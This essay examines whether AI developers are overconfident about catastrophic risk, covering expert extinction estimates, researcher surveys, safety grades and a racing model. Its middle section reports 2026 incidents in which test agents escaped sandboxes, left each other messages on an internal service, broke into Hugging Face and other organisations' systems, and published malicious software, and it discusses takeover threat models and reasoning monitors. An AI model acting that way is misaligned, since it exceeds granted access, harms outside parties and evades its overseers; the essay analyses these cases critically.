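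Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. In 2025, around the time that Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, he called himself "relatively an optimist" and gave a "25 percent chance that things go really really badly". One of the risks that worried him was "the autonomous danger of the model". The later figure matches the top of his earlier range, but "really really badly" is vague and could include outcomes that nearly everyone survives, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power. His view of the risk of extinction may therefore not have changed.

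Alexandr Wang of Meta gave no number in his post of November 2026, but he warned that people could lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". According to Common Dreams, he wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He strongly believed that a good future was possible, though it would probably require the whole industry to depart from its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with the post but pointed out that Wang did not say that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should step in.

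Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, believes the probability of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Critics who think developers simply deny the danger can point to at least this one very senior example. But his view is not typical of the industry's leaders. According to Understanding AI, many people in the industry accept that someone will build superhuman AI and that it will become powerful, but disagree about whether anyone can get it to pursue good goals.

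### Employees

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 led other employees to say what they thought. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely thought it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and that this was "not a marketing stunt". The International Business Times article *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that he hears the same people express fear in private.

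Evan Hubinger of Anthropic backed Coxon up. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance above 10% within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hubinger's estimate covers the years to 2036, whereas Coxon was talking about the "end of the decade", about four years away. Coxon also said only that his colleagues think AI *could* kill everyone by then, which someone who put the chance at 1% might say too.

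SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, recorded 22 video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and initially released 12. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he called an absurdly high number. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. Palisade says its sample is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

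Safety staff do not all agree, either. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects, as Barnett and colleagues do, that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports her objection and another from Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology. He thinks an AI system that tried to make a deadly virus would more likely fail than succeed, because otherwise designing drugs would be very easy.

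### A warning from OpenAI's board

The most senior person to give a recent warning was Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that governs safety and security across OpenAI. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In September 2026 he said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

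In three public lectures that November, Christiano went further and said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years. In a takeover, as he defined it, AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or shortly after a takeover, but he did not equate it with extinction. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real figure was much lower because nobody would develop AI in quite that way, but he still called the risk "exceptionally high" under realistic policies.

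Christiano's lectures show that someone with a formal role in overseeing OpenAI's safety thinks the danger is extreme. He was speaking only for himself, so they are not evidence of what the company's other directors believe. He also said that nobody has a quantitative model of a takeover or a set of similar past events to count, and that any figure for the risk is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion".

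### Comparing the estimates

The individual estimates cover different events, periods and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds an estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, although it relies on a report by a cryptocurrency news site.

| Person | Event | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | things go "really really badly" | none given | 25% |
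| Hubinger | human extinction | within ten years | above 10% |
| Nanda | human extinction | none reported | at least 10% |
| Irving | human extinction | none given | about 50% |
| Williams | human extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | the fastest and easiest development | about 50% |

Differences in the period can greatly change how two estimates compare. If the risk were the same every year, which is unrealistic, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 1% a year, or 3.1% over three years. Williams's 70% would then be more than twenty times Hubinger's lower bound, rather than seven times. But if Hubinger thinks nearly all the danger will come soon, seven times is about right. Williams was also assuming that nobody slows AI down, so the two might disagree less about AI than about how governments and companies will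 respond.

### Surveys of researchers

Surveys can reach people who don't post their fears online. The largest come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. In its two most recent surveys, it invited researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences to estimate the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2023 figures come from Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and those for the later survey come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

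| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| When researchers answered | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Researchers in the sample | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median risk | 5% | 10% |
| Mean risk | 16.2% | 18.3% |

AI Impacts put this question to only part of the 2023 sample, and 1,321 people answered it. It did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026, when they were more than a year and a half old, so they do not reflect researchers' reactions to the incidents of summer 2026.

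The median doubled, but this overstates how far opinion moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If 51 people in a group of 100 say 5% and 49 say 10%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if just two people switch from 5% to 10%. Something similar may have happened here. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question in the later survey, 51% of researchers gave a risk of at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%. The mean rose by about two points. It is well above the median because a minority are very worried, with 26% of researchers giving a risk of at least 25%.

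The answers also depend on the wording. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked researchers to divide 100% among five possible effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, just over half the 16.2% on the direct question about extinction or disempowerment, although the category is arguably broader. Perhaps people assign less probability to bad outcomes when they also have to assign probabilities to good ones. In 2024 the wording made an even bigger difference to forecasts of timing. Researchers forecast a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the date for a 50% chance of every occupation being automated at 2098.

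The results could be quite inaccurate even for AI researchers in general, because so many people did not reply. One reader of a cross-posted AI Impacts article suggested that researchers who aren't worried may not have opened the 2023 survey. If the 85% who did not respond would have averaged 2%, the mean for everyone would be about 4% instead of 16%. The reader acknowledged that AI Impacts had taken steps to reduce this bias and had found no sign of it when comparing individual questions. The bias could also go the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

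Possibly few of the respondents work for a frontier developer, which is a more serious limit for the argument about those companies. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably under-represents their researchers, because they now publish less at the conferences and journals where it collected names.

### Familiarity with safety research

Field surveyed experts to find out why they disagree. He emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Two-thirds were academics, about 16% (some 18 people) worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5 and said how well they knew various technical terms.

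Industry respondents were the most inclined to say that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, with a mean score of 3.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. Across all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks, a view compatible with thinking the risks are overstated.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about safety research. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Field infers that researchers might worry more if they understood the basic concepts. If he is right, this is a misjudgement that critics of the industry could correct by explaining those concepts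 better.

But the causation could easily run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to, and people who join such a programme are likely to be both worried and well read. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could say that people fear these systems because they don't understand how they work.

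Kestin and Soares got a different result when they polled the audience at a talk by Soares at Harvard in March 2026. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, those who had read a lot about the arguments did not start with higher estimates than those who had read little. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the topic beforehand, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two gave a lower one. The audience chose to attend, and ten experts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result makes it less likely that familiarity always increases concern.

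None of these studies gives a representative picture of what frontier developers' employees believe. The broad surveys probably reach too few of them, Field's 18 industry respondents may not have worked at frontier developers, and the people who post warnings or agree to interviews are self-selected. A confidential poll of everyone at one company would be far more informative. No one has published such a poll, so Coxon's claim about what "the people building AI" believe is still only the impression of a well-placed colleague.

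### Do they mean it?

People can say that AI might kill everyone without believing it. A warning may impress investors by making a product sound powerful, or help a company seem responsible. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. But a company also has reasons to sound calm, since frightening people invites regulation and lawsuits. If Coxon is right that executives tone down their fears for the press, their public estimates of the danger are lower than their private ones.

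Some evidence suggests that the warnings are not just marketing. Coxon gave up his job to give his warning. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey, most of whom probably had no frontier product to promote, gave a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18%, which is close to Amodei's range. A leader inventing a frightening number for publicity would have had no particular reason to stay so close to what ordinary researchers say.

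Ten per cent comes up often in estimates of the danger. Hubinger and Nanda use it as a lower bound, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", while adding that "nobody knows how to estimate it". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when researchers put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers, the median answer was 10.0%, and the answers varied far less than those of human experts. Language models learn from what people write, so the result may mean only that 10% has become the conventional answer. If so, people who give this number have not necessarily judged the risk independently, and their agreement is weaker evidence that the number is right.

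Some people may not have a settled estimate. In the Harvard audience, 35 of the 89 people chose a different probability range after about an hour of talk and discussion, and on average people became more confident in their answers. Experts presumably change their minds less readily, but the effect of wording on AI Impacts' results suggests that many of them also work out an answer when asked. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that developers do not believe their own warnings "in a deep way", but this assumes that developers have a deeper belief that contradicts the warnings. Some may have only a vague unease, which one person might report as 5% and another as 25%.

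Asking people what they want to happen is another way to learn how seriously they take the risk. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 675 researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower speed, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Since nobody would fall behind rivals under that assumption, competition doesn't explain why most of these researchers didn't choose a slowdown. They may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, or that slowing down would not make AI any safer. Staff at frontier developers might have answered differently, and both groups might answer differently now.

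### What a high estimate leaves open

If Amodei, Hubinger and Christiano mean roughly what they say, they are not denying the danger, and a critic needs another explanation for why their companies build AI. But someone can give a high estimate of the danger and still be overconfident.

An estimate of 25% may still be too low, and Yudkowsky and Soares would regard it as wildly optimistic. An estimate of the overall risk also implies a judgement about control. Suppose a developer is certain that someone will build superintelligence, and that it will be disastrous if alignment fails and harmless otherwise. A stated risk of 25% then amounts to 75% confidence that alignment will work. That might seem very bold to someone who has seen alignment methods fail repeatedly, even though putting the risk of catastrophe at 25% sounds humble. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by a former OpenAI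 researcher, alleges overconfidence of this kind. According to CBS News, the group wrote that the industry had persuaded itself it could work out how to control superintelligence "on the fly".

We can also infer something about the payoffs a developer has in mind from their stated estimate of the risk. In the decision model from the first section, a developer who puts the risk at 10% goes ahead only if the gain from success is more than a ninth of the loss from disaster. At 25% the gain must be more than a third of the loss, and at 50% it must be larger than the loss. It is hard to see how anyone who counted human extinction as a loss to everybody could think the gain was even a third as large, unless they expected AI to bring enormous benefits, such as an end to most disease. Someone who puts the risk at 25% and builds anyway must therefore expect such benefits, give little weight to other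 people's losses, or think that staying out would not remove the risk.

Many employees seem to hold the third view. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk. For someone who thinks like this, the decision depends on how much the risk would change if they or their company stopped, rather than on p(doom) itself. Suppose a company correctly puts the risk at 25% and believes it would rise to 30% if it withdrew and left the field to less careful rivals. It will think its work cuts the risk by five percentage points. But if its presence makes everyone race faster, and the risk without it would be only 22%, its work adds three points. Its p(doom) would be right, but its reason for building would rest on a mistake about its own importance. Interviewers routinely ask AI executives for their p(doom), but they would learn more about overconfidence by asking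 how high it would be if the executive's company closed.

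## Have developers been overconfident in judgements that can be checked?

Nobody can yet check a developer's estimate of the chance of extinction, but some smaller judgements can be checked, such as whether a test environment will contain a model or when a research project will finish. If developers are generally overconfident, they should tend to be overconfident in these judgements too.

### Containing AI models under test

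In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents, which carried out long series of actions without a person approving each one. Some agents that could not solve their tasks looked for the answers on the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

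OpenAI had relied on a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what a model can affect. It intended the agents to work without open access to the internet and without contacting agents on other tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it applies to its public products to see what the models could do without them. It also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. Apart from ordinary network-security alarms, OpenAI depended almost entirely on the sandbox.

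The agents began leaving each other messages on an internal OpenAI service in May, and staff had several chances to notice that something was wrong. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using the improvised message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | Let the work continue |
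| 27 June | An alarm went off, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run | Advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Another alarm revealed that someone had taken administrator control of the internal service | Took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
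| 19–20 July | A further alarm led to credentials stolen from Hugging Face | Began shutting down the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI has not published any estimate it made beforehand of the chance of an escape, so nobody can compare a stated probability with the result. But it had little basis for assuming that the models would find no flaws in the sandbox, because it was running ExploitGym precisely because it did not know how good they were at finding flaws. OpenAI says that its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time", and it could not have repaired the flaws through which the agents got out, since nobody had known about them. The criticism does not rely on hindsight, however, because OpenAI could have made it before the test began.

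The ignored warnings look worse, but it is less clear whose judgement was at fault. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the alarm of 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. If so, the people who restarted the tests were badly informed rather than stubborn. The decision of 27 June is harder to excuse, since the responders had already connected the alarm to the message board. OpenAI doesn't explain why they thought the run could continue. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but says in its blog post of the same day that they "should have".

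There may also have been earlier warnings. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Such warnings would make the trust in the sandbox harder to defend, but one anonymous remark isn't enough to establish how serious those incidents were or who knew of them.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This suggests that the company missed an easy chance to prevent the breach. The claim probably somewhat overstates the software's ability, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

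There is little independent evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the public has mainly the company's own account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The investigators studied how the agents behaved but did not assess how well the safeguards worked. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title for Redwood Research puts the number of agents at about 1,200 in the week of 7 to 13 July.

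#### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic told the models in its cybersecurity evaluations that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and believed this itself. But a misconfiguration by Anthropic and an outside testing company, Irregular, had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, which the models had mostly taken for part of the exercise. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers.

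The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not look for them until OpenAI disclosed its own breach in July. It began its review on 23 July and had found all three by the next day, although the evidence had been in its records for up to three months. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every internet connection before the tests, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. This is fairly good evidence of overconfidence about isolation, because the company could have tested its belief with modest effort but relied on it instead.

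Less is public about the other companies. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that Anthropic's models hacked four companies and Meta's hacked one. A former member of OpenAI's safety staff, writing in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, says that Meta, like Anthropic, did not notice its incident until OpenAI's became public. Babel's *A fear of AI has overshadowed wars in the US* says in one sentence that Google's models also got out of control during tests. This is weak evidence, because the article gives no details and mistakenly calls OpenAI's test environment "Hugging Face".

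#### Was it ordinary misconfiguration?

Some critics think that talk of "rogue" AI hides an ordinary security failure. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, attribute the OpenAI breach to "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards". They say there is no evidence that the company could not have controlled its agents, and worry that investigators who ask why a model misbehaved will end up making the company's defence for it. Two outside researchers made similar criticisms of the setup to Scientific American. One of them, Saxe, said OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the rest of the world, but acknowledged that he did not know the details.

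Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, also argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents. He adds that the agents were coordinating as instructed, which conflicts with OpenAI's statement that agents with different tasks found their own way to collaborate. Anthropic says its own incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software through which a model acts).

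Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* replies that a badly built test environment does not make the model's behaviour any less misaligned. OpenAI asked for answers to a test and presumably never thought to forbid breaking into other companies. The two readings are compatible, because one is about the barrier and the other is about what the agents did once they could get past it.

If the critics are right about the misconfiguration, it is easier to argue that developers were overconfident about containment. Engineers have known for decades how to isolate a computer, so a company that wrongly felt sure it had done so misjudged something fairly well understood. But the incidents would then be weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a company can fix a careless network setup without learning whether it could control a system much cleverer than its staff.

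The critics' emphasis on management also allows for an explanation other than overconfidence. OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness, since some tests needed web browsing or software downloads. Managers may have misjudged how dangerous this was, but they may also have had a fair idea of the danger and accepted it to get useful results, which would not be overconfidence.

### Schedules for safety research

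In July 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a new OpenAI team in *Introducing Superalignment*. The team would try to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human at alignment research, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. Leike and Sutskever called the goal very ambitious and said they might fail, but they were optimistic.

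OpenAI broke up the team ten months later, in May 2024, as both leaders left. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised fifth. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

The deadline is July 2027, so OpenAI has not technically missed it. Someone might still solve the problem by then, but it would be odd to credit a schedule that the company stopped following after less than a year. Events also did not test whether four years would have been enough with the promised resources. If Leike's account is right, the team's founders misjudged how much their company would give up for safety once it had products to sell, but competing demands for computing power explain why that misjudgement turned out so badly.

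OpenAI has since set dates for capability goals, including an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For safety, it set a condition instead. In its response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says it must keep its safeguards ahead of the risks, "including pacing capabilities when needed to meet that standard". This is arguably more sensible than a deadline, since nobody knows how long alignment will take, but it is harder to check because OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition.

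Outside reviewers have given the industry's safety plans and practices low grades. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in its *AI Safety Index*. In both the July and December 2025 editions, no company received more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at or above human level. The former OpenAI employee writing in DT Next runs Guidelight AI Standards, which recently assessed the companies' safety practices more generally and gave none of them more than a C-plus.

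Both groups want stricter rules, and their grades are expert opinions about documents and practices. A low grade suggests that a company is pursuing very powerful AI without a convincing plan for controlling it. It does not show whether the company's leaders expect to find a plan in time, which might be overconfidence, or feel they can't wait for one.

### Forecasts of capability

Developers have a better record of delivering promised capabilities on time than many sceptics would have predicted. If developers were overconfident about everything, we would expect those capabilities to arrive late or never.

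In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had one. OpenAI meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

This result is impressive if OpenAI's account is accurate, but it is limited evidence of good calibration. Altman had said the company might fail completely and gave no probability of success. OpenAI also judged the result by its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Managers would disagree about whether such an agent counts as an intern. To settle the question fairly, OpenAI would have needed to publish a pass mark in advance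 and let someone else apply it.

Dario Amodei's forecasts about programming were more specific. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might write essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic later reported, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), that Claude models wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. This figure is self-reported and covers only Anthropic, which had strong reasons to use AI early. If Amodei meant programmers in general, his forecast was probably much less accurate.

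Still, the share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so someone who expected little change would have been far more wrong than Amodei. His error was mostly about timing, and his window of only three months for such a large change is a plausible example of overprecision.

People outside the companies have often made the opposite error, underestimating AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, asked specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) how likely AI was to perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists gave a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent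 results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

Repeated surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck than a single surprise, even though scores on different AI tests tend to rise together. This record therefore gives little support to the sceptics' charge that developers are fooling themselves about what they can build. However, forecasts about research interns and code are very different from forecasts about superintelligence, and developers who expect fast progress can also work to bring it about.

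A developer can correctly predict how capable its models will become and still misjudge the controls they need. OpenAI publicly expected its models to be doing research by September, but two months before that date it tested them in a sandbox that they could escape. OpenAI says in its technical report that it needed stronger controls in light of what the models turned out to be able to do. At least some people at the company had apparently underestimated the models. A company's security staff can plan for weaker models than its leaders expect.

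### How much faster does AI make programmers?

The best experiment on misjudgement in AI-assisted work is a randomised trial run at METR and reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 16 programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well, not frontier AI developers. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

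Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. Even after finishing the work, they believed AI had cut it by 20%.

The researchers also asked experts who were not doing the tasks for forecasts. Economists predicted a time saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%, so both groups were further from the actual result than the programmers were. Since people with no personal stake in the tasks made the same mistake, it seems to have come from too much faith in the tools rather than from the programmers' vanity.

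The slowdown may not have lasted. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Neither estimate ruled out a small slowdown. METR thought the estimates probably understated the benefit, because many programmers left out of the experiment tasks they were reluctant to do without AI.

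The original programmers' belief that AI helped them may therefore have become true, though they first held it for poor reasons. Their experience is a good reason to distrust anyone's feeling that AI has sped up their work, including that of staff at frontier companies. It is unknown whether those staff make errors of the same size, because they use newer models, often on different kinds of code, and the first trial covered only people with long experience of a particular project.

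### Hindsight and the choice of cases

The containment failures are the most worrying part of this record, but also the part where it is easiest to judge developers unfairly, because people who know how something turned out tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. In an experiment the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and estimated the chances of several outcomes. Those who had been told which outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than the others did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know.

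Readers of OpenAI's timeline are in a similar position. The alarm of 27 June looks decisive because they know what happened in July. To judge the responders fairly, they would need to know how many similar alarms the responders had correctly ignored that spring. Letting the run continue looks reckless if there were two, but it might have been a reasonable decision that went wrong if there were hundreds.

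A second problem with a list of failures is that it leaves out the sandboxes that held, since companies rarely write incident reports about them. Suppose a company runs 100 independent tests and correctly estimates that each has a 1% chance of an escape. Its estimates are perfectly calibrated, but it still has a 63% chance of seeing at least one escape. A critic who hears only about the escape might conclude that the 1% estimate was far too low.

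Anthropic is unusual in having published the total number of test runs it reviewed. It found that models had broken into real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This arguably low rate does not measure how often Anthropic was wrong about isolation, since the connection may also have been open in runs where the model never used it. The six runs were also not independent, because four involved the same scenario and target.

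The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned after the first two disclosures that they "do not establish an industry pattern". The later disclosures make a pattern more plausible, but a company that reviews its records carefully tends to look worse than one that doesn't. The disclosed cases can therefore understate failures as well as exaggerate them. Anthropic's record would have looked clean without its review, and neither of the two organisations it first managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

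This does not excuse a company that had no good grounds for its confidence. It takes many cases to show that a company is more confident than its record warrants, but a single case can sometimes show that it was more confident than its evidence warranted. Anthropic trusted a connection it had not properly checked, and OpenAI trusted a sandbox to contain models while it was still measuring their ability to break out. Those would have been weak grounds for confidence even if nothing had gone wrong.

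### What a scored record would need

To find out whether developers are miscalibrated about safety, someone would have to collect their forecasts before the results were known. For example, a team could record before each test the probability that an agent will reach the internet, that it will access another party's system, and that staff will notice within an hour. The forecasts would have to be worded exactly enough for two independent readers to agree on whether each event had happened. An outside body would then check the logs and publish every forecast, including the successful but unremarkable ones.

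Overconfidence is hard to detect from a small number of forecasts. Suppose a team forecasts a 1% chance of escape before each of 200 independent tests. If its forecasts were right, it should expect about two escapes, and the chance of six or more would be only about 1.6%. With 20 tests, a single escape would be weak evidence that the forecasts were too low.

The choice of scoring rule matters too. The common Brier score averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If escapes occur in 3% of tests, a team that always predicts 3% will average 0.0291 and one that always predicts 1% will average 0.0295. The second team understates the risk by two-thirds, but its score is only about 1% worse. A logarithmic score is better for rare and serious failures because it heavily penalises people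 for calling something nearly impossible when it then happens. Under that rule, the second team's score would be about 10% worse.

Companies would also need to stop people from making forecasts that affect their own bonuses or launch dates, or at least collect separate forecasts from staff with no such stake. Otherwise a team might forecast 1% because a higher number would delay its test. A bad score would then show that the published forecasts were too low, but not what the team believed.

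Even an excellent record would have limits. Models change quickly, so a team that was well calibrated about one generation may be wrong about the next. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that the whole record would come from systems too weak to kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's results suggest that this worry is reasonable. When it scored its 2022 tournament, it found little relationship between how accurate people's near-term forecasts had been and how likely they thought a long-run catastrophe was, so the scores could not show whose view of the long-run risk was right.

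## Can competition produce unsafe development without any misjudgement?

A developer that forecast every danger perfectly could still build something dangerous if it expected to lose more by holding back. Coxon and Marks both described this kind of pressure at Anthropic, but testimony can't show whether the pressure would be enough by itself to cause unsafe development, because real developers may be both under pressure and mistaken. A modeller can separate the two by assuming that nobody is mistaken about the danger and working out what competitors would do.

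### A race in which everyone knows the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind, and a lot of later work builds on it. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

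Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is its capability minus its safety level, c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, for example, the chance of disaster is 30%, whatever precautions the other teams took.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

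Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s and that success is worth 1 − e to the second team. The second team will therefore not try to overtake if

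s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The teams could reach this point through a series of small cuts to safety. If both began with complete safety, the leader would win and the second team would get 0.5. The second team could get more by cutting its safety to just below 0.8 and winning, so the leader would have to cut its own safety to stay ahead, and so on. The cuts stop when the leader reaches 0.4 and the second team reaches 0.2. The second team could still win by cutting further, but its chance of success would be below 20%, and it already expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from letting the leader win.

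Every team in this race knows the risk exactly, and the leader goes ahead even though its project will probably end in disaster. The leader and the second team would both be better off if they could bind themselves to complete safety, since the leader would get 1 instead of 0.4 and the second team 0.5 instead of 0.2. So the model shows that competition can produce very unsafe development without overconfidence, hubris or any other misjudgement of the danger.

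### Knowing more about rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also analysed races in which teams know less about capabilities. In one version no team knows any capability, even its own, and in another each team knows only its own. They assume capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters relative to skimping on safety. The table applies their formulas to races with a maximum of 1 and an enmity of 0.5.

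| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

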